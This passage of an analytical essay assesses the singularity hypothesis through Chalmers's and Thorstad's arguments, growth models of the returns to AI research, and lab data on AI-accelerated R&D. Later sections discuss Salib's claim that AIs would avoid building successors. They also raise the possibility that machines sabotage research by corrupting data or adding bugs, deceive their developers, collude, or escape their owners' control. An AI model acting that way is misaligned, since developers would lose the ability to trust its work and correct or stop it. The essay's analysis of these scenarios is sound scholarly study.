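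Designers can also do what Chalmers calls "hill-leaping", which means going straight to a promising area they see some distance away. In a later example from computer chess, DeepMind built AlphaZero around a network that learned from its own games, rather than refining Deep Blue's hand-written rules.

Hill-leaping answers the worry about foothills well, but it is a poor answer to diminishing returns, because each leap could be harder to find than the last or could gain less height.

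### Where the superteacher parallel holds

Chalmers discussed a "teaching explosion" as a possible parody of Good's argument. The parody needs its own proportionality thesis, which Chalmers thought arguably fails even for ordinary teachers.

Some AI development closely resembles teaching. When developers keep a network's size and structure fixed and improve only its training data, the network's capacity limits the results, much as a brain's capacity limits what a pupil can learn. An AI that kept improving the training data for successors of the same size and structure would probably face diminishing returns too.

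Designing AI differs from teaching because designers can change the learner itself. Engineers can enlarge a network or rewrite its learning rule, but a teacher cannot give a pupil more neurons. A copy of a trained network also starts with everything the original learned, whereas every new class of pupils has to begin again. Enlarging a network takes computing power, though, so if hardware stopped improving, designing AI would become more like teaching.

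### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

David Thorstad's paper, published online in 2024 and in print in 2025, addresses the question that the symposium neglected. Thorstad called the growth assumptions behind the singularity "implausible" in his 2022 working paper, but "undersupported" in the published version. He now mainly argues that advocates have not met their burden of proof. For the sake of argument, he grants that general intelligence is a coherent concept and that AI may approach the human level. He disputes that its intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above ours.

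Thorstad thinks sustained growth this fast would be so unusual that a few suggestive considerations can't make it credible. This objection is most persuasive against the fastest scenarios. In Nick Bostrom's 2014 model, as Thorstad describes it, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Chalmers's argument requires much slower growth. A hundredfold rise over thirty years takes growth of about 17 per cent a year, whereas the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 41 per cent a year for roughly half a century.

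Transistor counts are not intelligence, however, and fast growth often stops. Thorstad gives the example of world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A famous model from 1960 implied that the population would become infinite by 2026. It is now a little over 8 billion, and Thorstad cites a projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

**Good ideas become harder to find.** Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The first fish live in shallow water and bite readily, while the later ones are shrewder and live deeper, so each takes longer to catch. He gives three examples:

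- **Drugs.** For every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, US regulators approved more than forty drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s.
- **Farming.** Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased agricultural research spending by over 60 per cent, but growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.
- **Computer chips.** Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold. Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity every two years, continued only because companies put vastly more labour and capital into research.

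Thorstad doesn't think that replacing human researchers with machines would solve the problem of diminishing returns. Part of the decline comes from the growing amount that researchers have to know, which machines would handle well. But he argues that the rest would affect machines too, since any sensible search finds the easy discoveries first.

I think he is right that ideas will get harder to find, but this doesn't show that the proportionality thesis fails. That depends on whether the designers improve faster than the problem gets harder, and the chip example is less discouraging than it looks. There were about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, so an eighteen-fold fall in productivity means that each doubling took roughly 14 per cent more research than the one before. Chip companies had to supply that extra research themselves, whereas in an intelligence explosion the product also does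 the research. If each doubling made the designers at least 14 per cent more productive, they could keep up.

The drug figures suggest that research can get harder much faster than it did for chips, and this might happen in AI. Thorstad warns that even a slow decline in productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many cycles, but improvements in the designers compound too. He concedes that several arguments for the singularity already use growth models that include diminishing productivity. This means that diminishing productivity alone is not enough to rule out an explosion.

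Thorstad points out that a single bottleneck can slow a whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time can be sped up but the remaining tenth can't, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster. Improving hardware also involves mining, building factories and generating electricity, and he doubts that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

This objection is strong against an explosion within days or months, but weaker against one that takes decades. At two years each, the series of 49 generations lasts 98 years. If a tenth of that work can't be sped up, the series still takes about ten years. To finish within thirty years, the share that can't be sped up has to be below about 31 per cent. A commenter on *Summary against the singularity hypothesis*, a forum post about Thorstad's paper, also accepted that there may be bottlenecks but didn't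 think they count against a fast takeoff.

**Physical constraints.** Transistors are approaching the size of atoms, chips overheat if they use too much power, and new factories cost billions of dollars. Thorstad infers that any route to better AI will eventually meet similar limits. Chalmers can agree, because his argument needs only enough generations of AI to reach AI++. If resources ran out before then, that would be a situational defeater.

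**Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.** Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues covering chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. Thorstad invites anyone who thinks these metrics are misleading to propose others that show consistent exponential growth.

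Thorstad's evidence from chess and Go depends heavily on the scale. Both games use Elo ratings, where a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score ten points for every one the opponent scores. Each further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten, so a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds. METR's time horizons, which did not exist when he wrote, also look like the kind of metric he asked for, since they rose more than fourfold within a year. But they are measured in hours of skilled work, and neither those hours nor Elo points are a natural unit of intelligence.

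More computing power still doesn't automatically bring proportionally more intelligence. This matters if AI systems improve their successors mainly by giving them more computing power, but much less if they do so by finding better designs.

### Why the Turing example fails

Thorstad also criticizes Chalmers's argument directly. He says that the claim about 10 per cent increases merely restates the proportionality thesis, so the argument's only support is the comparison with Turing, and he makes two objections to that comparison.

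His first objection is that the example is local. Sceptics can accept that the thesis held in Turing's day, when the easiest discoveries were still available, but still expect it to fail later.

The second is that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design. The thesis is about intelligence, but the example compares what two people could design. Thorstad thinks many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much less able to design intelligent systems, which is hard to explain if design ability rises in proportion to intelligence.

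Chalmers could restate the thesis in terms of design ability alone, as his argument about G allows. Thorstad replies that this fails for two reasons. It isn't obvious that the machines Turing designed could design anything themselves. It also isn't obvious that the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was small, since Turing's achievements are good evidence that it was large.

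Both objections seem right, and there is another from the history of computing. Konrad Zuse had a programmable computer running in Berlin in 1941, and a team in Pennsylvania completed the ENIAC in 1945. Several groups built computers within a few years of each other, which suggests that training, money and the available technology mattered as well as individual brilliance. An average person without that training, money and technology is therefore a poor comparison.

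Without the example, Chalmers's 2010 paper offers very little evidence for the proportionality thesis, its most important assumption, and his 2012 reply adds none, though the thesis could still be true.

### Replies to Thorstad

Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, a philosopher at Rutgers University, and Tom Davidson of Forethought Research responded to recent philosophical critics of the singularity hypothesis in *Rebooting the singularity* (2025). Announcing the paper that July, Kirk-Giannini (2025) wrote that there are more good arguments for the hypothesis, and fewer against it, than many philosophers assume.

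They define the singularity hypothesis as the claim that rapid technological progress will follow once AI systems can contribute to AI research, and they distinguish a weak version from a strong one. In their view, the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, has much better arguments behind it and is less vulnerable to the usual objections. They also defend the strong version, using evidence about progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when strong growth would occur.

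Retreating to a weaker claim makes sense for deciding whether to worry about AI, but it gives less support to Chalmers's conclusion that there will be AI++. A burst of rapid progress could be dangerous and still end far below that level.

The talk *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concluded that the most extreme takeoff scenarios are highly improbable, but that it is credible that recursive self-improvement could change the capabilities of systems such as language models quickly enough to matter for safety. The mathematics in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also suggests that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic modelling implies. Thorstad's doubts about the fastest scenarios therefore seem well founded, but Chalmers's argument never depended on them.

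Kirk-Giannini also debated a critic in the comments on a forum post about *Rebooting the singularity*. The paper's model assumes by default that doubling the available computing power doubles the number of AI researchers. The critic objected that copies of one system cannot substitute for different people, and that language models need exponentially more computing power for linear gains in accuracy.

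Kirk-Giannini answered that the copies would work on many tasks in parallel instead of doing one task more accurately. He imagined a machine that duplicates Ava, a talented researcher at a leading lab. Her copies would all start with the same background, but they could retrain and develop new ideas, as engineers do. But a company that hires from a limited pool of talent has to accept weaker candidates as it grows.

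The critic agreed that a few copies of Ava would raise output roughly in proportion, but expected diminishing returns after that, because a company staffed only by Avas would have all her blind spots. The critic also doubted that five copies of a chatbot would produce research ideas five times as good as one copy's.

Each side is right about a different kind of work. Adding copies of a machine researcher helps most when the work can be divided into many separate experiments, and least when progress depends on a single idea that no copy is likely to have. AI research involves both kinds of work, so how far a growing population of machines could offset the increasing difficulty of the problems depends on the mix, which philosophical argument can't determine.

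## What growth models and laboratory data say about returns to AI research

Research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, but if machines do the research, each discovery also makes the researchers better. Economists have a standard way to weigh these two effects against each other, and several groups have applied it to AI.

### Harder ideas and faster growth

The model depends on one number, *r*, the returns to research. It is the number of times AI capability doubles when cumulative research input, meaning all the research done so far, doubles once. If *C* is capability and *R* is cumulative research, then in suitable units

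*C* = *R*<sup>*r*</sup>

Suppose also that AI systems do all the research, so that the amount they do each month grows in step with their capability.

If *r* is 2, doubling capability takes 2<sup>1/2</sup>, or 1.41, times as much cumulative research. Starting from 100 units of past research, the first doubling needs 41 more units, the second 59 and the third 83. Each doubling needs 41 per cent more research than the one before, which is what economists mean when they say that ideas get harder to find. But the researchers are also twice as productive after each doubling, so the next doubling takes only 1.41/2, or about 0.71, times as long, and growth accelerates.

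In general, each doubling takes 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup> times as long as the one before. The last column of the table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| *r* | Research needed, relative to the last doubling | Time taken, relative to the last doubling | Time for a hundredfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 3 years |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 years |
| 0.7 | 2.69 | 1.35 | 18 years |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 99 years |

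Growth accelerates when *r* is above 1. When *r* is 2, the formula puts infinitely many doublings into about three and a half years, so it must break down at some point. When *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, but capability still grows without limit.

If every generation of machines takes the same time to build, Chalmers's fixed minimum gain per generation requires *r* to be at least 1. His conclusion can hold with a lower *r*, because capability would still rise a hundredfold within two decades if *r* were 0.7. If *r* were 0.5, the same rise would take a century, which is too slow to count as "within decades".

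The model omits several things that could change these times. People still do part of the research, so research effort does not yet grow in step with capability. Experiments need computing power as well as researchers. A better system also starts to speed up work on its successor only after a delay. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats that delay as one of three quantities that govern the feedback, along with the strength of the feedback and the growing difficulty of further progress.

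The model also keeps *r* constant, but some kinds of progress have low limits. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the example of software that already uses a chip at 50 per cent efficiency and so can become at most twice as efficient. They expect AI to help most with the parts of model training where results are easy to check, which could produce a "growth spurt" that ends when the other parts become the bottleneck.

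### Bostrom's equation

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains a more general formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled design effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how much of that effort each further unit of intelligence requires. The *r* model is a special case in which the machine supplies all the optimisation power. Constant recalcitrance then corresponds to an *r* of 1, falling recalcitrance to an *r* above 1, and rising recalcitrance to an *r* below 1.

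In the example that Thorstad criticizes, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months. These figures assume that outside designers, working alone at a constant rate, would double the machine's intelligence every 18 months, and that the machine starts out contributing as much as they do. The second doubling then takes under five months and the third under three. In the *r* model, this makes *r* infinite, because each doubling needs no more research than the last.

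Moore's law is the obvious precedent for steady doubling, but each doubling took chip companies about 14 per cent more research than the last. This corresponds to an *r* of about 5, which is far above 1 but well below the infinite *r* that constant effort would imply. The chip figures therefore count against the speed Bostrom describes, but not against acceleration itself.

Thorstad's demand for strong evidence is harder to meet. Bostrom called a takeoff "fast" if it took minutes, hours or days and "moderate" if it took months or years, and he argued that one or the other was highly likely. Supporting such a claim with the *r* model would require measuring *r* in AI research itself and giving a reason to expect it to stay high while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude.

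### Estimates of *r*

One way to measure *r* is to divide the growth rate of the results by the growth rate of the research effort. The usual measure of results is algorithmic efficiency, the reduction in the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that efficiency triples every year. They put *r* at 1 because research staff and computing power for experiments were also growing roughly threefold a year.

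Other estimates of efficiency growth give quite different answers. Dividing each by the same threefold growth in effort gives:

| Estimated yearly growth in efficiency | Implied *r* |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training, small models) | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (initial training, largest models) | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (initial training) | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (all stages of development) | 2.1 |

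Cunningham and colleagues list all five figures but use only the 3-fold one in their calculation. The method also assumes that efficiency has been growing at a steady rate, which will stop being true if AI speeds up the research.

Researchers at Epoch AI applied a similar approach in 2024 to narrower kinds of software whose history is better documented. They found an *r* of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for image recognition. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought took 1.2 as their central estimate for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If the first doubling takes a year, a hundredfold rise takes five years at their central estimate, two and a half years at the top of the range and more than five centuries at the bottom. This range is too wide to show whether growth would accelerate.

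According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This supports the sceptical side less than it seems to, because ideas get harder to find at every finite value of *r*, including values well above 1. The sceptical argument depends on how quickly they get harder.

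A hundredfold rise in efficiency would also fall far short of superintelligence. In the data that Cunningham and colleagues use, a tenfold increase in computing power goes with a gain of about 15 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index. If better algorithms help as much as more computing power, a hundredfold rise in efficiency is worth about 30 points, less than the 41-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. The times in the first table are therefore too short as forecasts of AI++.

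### How strong is the loop today?

While people still do much of the research, *r* alone doesn't determine whether progress sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities:

1. **Returns to research**, or *r*.
2. **Help from AI:** how much research effort rises when the best model gains one point on the Capabilities Index.
3. **Pay-off in capability:** how many points the index gains when algorithmic efficiency rises by a given proportion.

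If the product of the three quantities is above 1, progress accelerates even with no growth in staff or computing power. With the first put at 1 and the third at 6.5, the second, which is the gain in research productivity per point of model score, has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

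The estimate of the actual figure starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when it was not clear that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more, and Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. The product is then 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or just under 0.6, which is too low for the loop to sustain itself.

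The result is sensitive to each input. If *r* were 2.1, as the fastest estimate of efficiency growth implies, the result would be about 1.2, and the loop would already be self-sustaining. If the engineers' real gain were twofold instead of fourfold, the result would be below 0.3 with *r* at 1 and about 0.6 with *r* at 2.1. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very probably too high, but they expect the help from each additional point to be growing. In METR's July note on the paper, two of them called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

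Naam was more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). He estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its strength at 0.1 to 0.2. He argued that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research, and that there was no sign yet of faster progress. He also said he could well be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

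A loop could also pass 1 for only a narrow set of capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the capabilities needed to improve algorithms from the broader ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The first could accelerate without the second, which Chalmers would call a correlation obstacle.

### What the laboratories report

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and humans still supervised the work counted as led by Claude. At that time Anthropic had not found a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. The share of work that AI leads does not measure how much research has sped up, because AI may be leading the easiest parts, or parts that were never holding up progress.

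The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. OpenAI made the measurements itself. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

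OpenAI's researchers use these systems heavily. The developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced a chart from an OpenAI report showing that the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 by late August. But spending is an input to research, so the chart doesn't show whether research output rose.

Staff estimates of their own productivity are the weakest evidence. In a METR survey published in May, technical workers estimated that AI tools had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times. Measured gains are smaller. In an early 2025 METR trial, experienced software developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. When METR repeated the trial with later tools, returning developers took an estimated 18 per cent less time, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The true gain may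 be larger, because the repeat trial lost some of the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the productivity of Anthropic's researchers, provided that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Some of his colleagues disagree.

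AI may also be getting better at deciding what research to do. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. This seems to conflict with the poor judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found in their agents, but making one good decision is easier than directing a project for six days.

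### METR's study of Anthropic

The most detailed outside study appeared on 5 November 2026. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

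METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, mostly by assisting people rather than by working alone. In informal polls, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

There are several reasons for caution about the main figure. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) adds that METR's index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. METR gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3.

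Outsiders also cannot check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

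The study still weakens one of Naam's arguments, that there was no sign of acceleration, because the clearest sign comes from models that Anthropic had not released.

### From a doubled pace to an explosion

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubled pace means AI is helping researchers far more than twofold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. Her estimate has three steps:

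1. Capability depends on training compute as well as on better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve roughly 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to become 2<sup>2</sup> to 3<sup>2</sup>, or 4 to 9, times as productive.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the gain needed to keep up the pace grows with time. After several months it might be about tenfold.

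She notes that this is close to the 12-fold gain the staff reported, and that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The calculation assumes the pace has doubled and works out how much AI would have to be helping, so it isn't independent evidence of the doubling. It also relies on a rough assumption about how labour and experiments combine.

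A doubled pace doesn't by itself imply an explosion, because a loop that cannot sustain itself also speeds up progress. Let *s* be the strength of the loop, the product that Cunningham and colleagues calculate. Each unit of progress that comes from people and extra computing power then leads to *s* more units through AI's help, those lead to *s*<sup>2</sup> more, and so on. When *s* is below 1, the total is

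1 + *s* + *s*<sup>2</sup> + *s*<sup>3</sup> + … = 1/(1 − *s*)

If *s* is 0.5, progress eventually settles at twice the pace it would have without AI. METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to values of *s* between about 0.2 and 0.7, if the pace has already settled and AI is responsible for all of the change. Cunningham and colleagues' figure of a little under 0.6 falls within that range. Naam's range of 0.1 to 0.2 would raise the pace by only 11 to 25 per cent.

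The current value of *s* could be higher than this, since the full effect of a stronger loop takes time to appear. Small increases in *s* also raise the pace more as *s* approaches 1. A rise from 0.5 to 0.6 takes the pace from 2 times to 2.5 times, while a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 takes it from 5 times to 10. The most useful evidence would therefore be whether the pace keeps climbing over the next year or two. METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent this in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

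Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress, plausibly caused by AI, at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra reports that the company told investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and she thinks it already has. The threshold is a sensible warning sign, but a company could cross it while *s* is still about 0.5.

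In September 2026 more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Anthropic's Jack Clark and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, published a paper titled *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* According to Srugim's *מיליוני חוקרים דיגיטליים*, they warn that once AI matches expert AI researchers, a single organisation could run the equivalent of millions of them, and they urge governments to prepare. Clark and Pachocki's support matters because they can see data that outsiders can't. But the paper argues for taking the possibility seriously, and even millions of AI researchers would not guarantee an explosion. If *r* is well below 1, they would produce a large burst of progress followed by slower and slower growth.

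In the *r* model, *s* equals *r* once AI does all the research, because research effort then grows in step with capability. As AI takes over more of the research, *s* should move from its present value towards *r*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, expects this shift to happen quickly, because a computer can check answers in AI research, as it can in mathematics. If he is wrong and AI's research judgement remains poor, *s* could stay below 1 even if *r* is above 1.

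## Motivational defeaters: builders or machines that choose not to go on

Estimates of the returns to AI research are about what people and machines could achieve if they kept trying, but either might stop. Chalmers allowed for this with the words "absent defeaters".

Chalmers starts from the premise that an agent will do something if it has the capacity, is sufficiently motivated and is in reasonably favourable circumstances. If a pianist can play a sonata but never does, she either doesn't want to or can't get to a piano. Likewise, if people or machines can create more intelligent systems but never do, either their motives or their circumstances must explain it. Chalmers calls a missing or contrary motive a motivational defeater, and an obstacle such as a disaster or a shortage a situational defeater.

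### Is the conclusion trivial?

A defeater, in Chalmers's sense, must prevent a singularity by stopping intelligent systems from using a capacity that they have. Other obstacles don't count, so a forecast that holds only "absent defeaters" is not as empty as it can look.

This leaves many ways for the conclusion to be false. Even if every laboratory and every machine tries as hard as it can, with all the money and electricity it needs, the gains could shrink and intelligence could level off, as in the series that McDermott described. There would then be no superintelligence and no defeater, so Chalmers would be wrong. He would also be wrong if programming ability exploded but nothing that people care about improved with it.

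Because of this clause, the argument concludes only that people and the machines they build will be able to produce superintelligence within centuries. It leaves open whether they will choose to. Chalmers thought nothing internal to AI could rule defeaters out, though one might argue on other grounds about how likely they are.

If there is no superintelligence by 2400, a defender could still abuse the clause by saying that nobody wanted it enough. That excuse is credible only with independent evidence that people were unwilling to build it, such as a treaty, a ban or a record of projects that their backers abandoned. If companies had spent heavily for a century trying to build it and failed, a lack of motivation would not explain the failure.

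The boundary of motivational defeaters is also vague, because how much motivation is "sufficient" depends on the price. If the next system would cost more than anyone is willing to pay, the failure to build it could be put down to either of two defeaters, weak motives or unfavourable circumstances, or to a lack of capacity. Chalmers noticed a similar vagueness about limited resources and thought it mattered little for his purposes. It matters more to anyone testing the argument, since only a lack of capacity counts against him.

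### Disinclination and active prevention

Chalmers divides motivational defeaters into disinclination, where those who could build the next system don't want to, and active prevention, where someone stops others from building it. Either can occur at any stage:

| Stage | Disinclination | Active prevention |
|---|---|---|
| On the way to AI | Researchers or their backers decide that human-level AI is too dangerous or not worth the cost | Governments stop the research by legal, financial or military means |
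| From AI to AI+ | Developers choose to stay at the human level, or human-level machines decline to help them go further | Governments restrict more advanced systems, or machines obstruct the research |
| From AI+ to AI++ | The AI+ does not want a successor | An AI+ stops people and other machines from building one |

Disinclination is more fragile than active prevention because nearly everyone has to share it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 groups can build the next system and each has a 95 per cent chance of deciding against it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 hold back is only about 8 per cent. Active prevention can work without unanimity, but only if someone has the power to find and stop every project. Chalmers doubted that people could keep up such prevention indefinitely.

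Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind. He gave no separate argument for this ranking, but his treatment of the alternatives suggests one. He expected foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+, and he thought there was at least a reasonable case that the relevant capacities would explode if nobody interfered. He could not rule out a disaster, but a decision to stop requires only that people or machines see a good reason to, and the possibility that an explosion would end the human race is one. He also thought it far from obvious that there would be any defeaters at all.

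The symposium did not settle which kind of defeater is most likely. Awret reports that the writer Pamela McCorduck thought structural obstacles were more likely, while the AI researcher Murray Shanahan considered scenarios with motivational defeaters.

### Why a machine might not want a successor

Chalmers gave two reasons why an AI+ might be disinclined to build a more intelligent system. People might design it that way, or it might be intelligent enough to realise that a successor was not in its interests.

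Designing AIs to be disinclined to build their successors would work only if every developer able to build an AI+ did so. Chalmers also discussed AIs that answer questions or carry out tasks but have no goals of their own. Such a system would work on its successor whenever its owners asked, so the owners' motives would decide what happened.

Chalmers gave the point about a machine's interests only a clause. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, made a full argument of it. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, begins with the standard case that advanced AI is dangerous to people:

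1. A highly capable system can have any goal, good or bad.
2. Almost any goal gives the system a reason to protect itself and to acquire power and resources.
3. Alignment, which means making a system's goals match its creator's, is hard.

None of these claims requires the creator to be human. A machine that builds a more capable machine would therefore run the same risk that people do, and a machine that understood this would hold back. (Salib says that words such as "fear" can be read as metaphors here. The argument needs only that the machine acts as if it were afraid.)

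A machine might have an advantage over people if it could pass its own goal on to its successor, but Salib uses the standard example of an AI that makes paper clips to show why this may fail.

The machine could give its successor a copy of its own instructions. But if those instructions reward a system only for the clips it makes itself, the successor is a stronger competitor for the same steel. The machine could avoid this by tying both systems to one shared score, but a system may not end up valuing the score it was trained on. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys, in places where there were always more chests than keys. When they moved it to places with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys, although half of them were useless, because it had learned to value keys. A paper-clip machine might likewise have come to value bending metal, and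 its successor might find casting more efficient and come to value that instead, which would be a disaster for the first machine.

The remaining option is to copy the learned goals directly. But they are spread across billions of connections in a network that nobody can read, so the machine would first have to work out how to read it.

### Which ability comes first

On Salib's account, whether a machine holds back depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: to improve itself, to recognise the risk, and to align an improved system with its own goals.

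| Order of abilities | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| Risk, improvement, alignment | Waits until it can align a successor |
| Risk, alignment, improvement | Waits until it can do both |
| Improvement, risk, alignment | Improves for a while, then stops until it can align a successor |
| Improvement, alignment, risk | Improves without stopping |
| Alignment before both others | Improves as soon as it can |

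Salib thinks the order in the top row is by far the most likely, because easier abilities usually come before harder ones. Most people can understand why a more capable machine with different goals would be dangerous, but few can improve on the best existing AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time once machines reach roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

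In Chalmers's terms, this is a motivational defeater on the way from AI to AI+, and it could also arise on the way to AI++. It would last only until some machine solved alignment, which might happen soon or never. The economist Joshua Gans had earlier reached a similar conclusion with formal models, but he relied on two assumptions that Salib doesn't need: that an AI could improve itself only by creating narrow systems specialised in gaining power, and that it could not solve alignment.

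### Replies to Salib

The more common view is that a machine able to improve itself would do so. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that this is because being smarter helps with almost any aim. Salib doesn't deny this, but argues that the added intelligence would serve the successor's aims, which may differ from the original's.

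Readers of Salib's shorter version on the Alignment Forum suggested improvements that avoid the danger. A machine could get faster processors, use better tools, train narrow programs for particular jobs, or make copies of itself that it deletes after each task. Salib agreed that some of these carry less risk but thought them less likely to transform what the machine can do. That seems too quick, because large numbers of fast copies could do a great deal of research. If these routes are safe for the machine, the plateau could be far above human level.

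Another reader suggested that a machine could change itself in small steps, check its goals after each step and restore a backup if they had shifted. Salib replied that the changed machine would have the new goals and would not want to go back. This is a good reply if the machine has to judge itself, but it is weaker if the unchanged original keeps control and tests a modified copy, though the original would have to detect a change in goals that the copy might hide.

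A more serious problem is that companies, not AI systems, decide whether to build the next generation of AI. Salib allows that people could push AI past the human level against the machines' wishes, and he excludes from his argument narrow systems that people use as tools for improving AI. Yet much of today's AI research looks more like these cases than like a machine deliberating about its future. By Anthropic's own figures, its models now lead a quarter of its AI research and development, and they do so because the company puts them to that work. Salib first posted his paper in May 2023, and the best systems have improved enormously since then without any sign of the plateau. This shows that machines' choices may matter little while people are in charge, though it doesn't refute Salib's claim about what machines would choose.

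Salib also replies that machines afraid of better machines might sabotage the research by corrupting data, adding bugs or producing misleading results. They might cooperate more easily than people, since they could show each other their code and there would be few of them at first. Such sabotage would be active prevention, and it would require machines that can deceive their developers and are united in wanting to. One reader objected that this arrangement hardly seems stable.

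### Whether one willing machine is enough

Chalmers considered the reply that a single AI+ is enough to produce a singularity. If just one such system greatly values creating still more intelligent systems, it will build them, and a singularity is inevitable whatever the others prefer.

He accepted that this may well be right if that system is the first AI+. If it comes later, other AI+ systems may already be able to control it, which may block the path to AI++.

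Even a willing first AI+ makes a singularity inevitable only if its owners want one too, or if it can escape their control. A single AI+ may be less capable than the whole team that built it, so it would need many copies of itself and a great deal of computing power, and the owners of these can switch them off.

Chalmers's other case also depends on more than which systems arrive first. The earlier systems would have to notice the willing machine, have the power to stop it and care enough to do so. Even a hundred AI+ systems would not stop it if they merely preferred not to build successors themselves.

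The counter-argument is stronger when it appeals to the number of AI+ systems. The more independent systems there are, the more likely it is that at least one wants to build a successor. Machines that build successors with the same inclination would also multiply, while those that decline would not. But the systems may not be independent, because a few companies using similar methods would probably produce machines with similar motives. If one AI+ declined, most of the others might too.

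### Goertzel's AI Nanny

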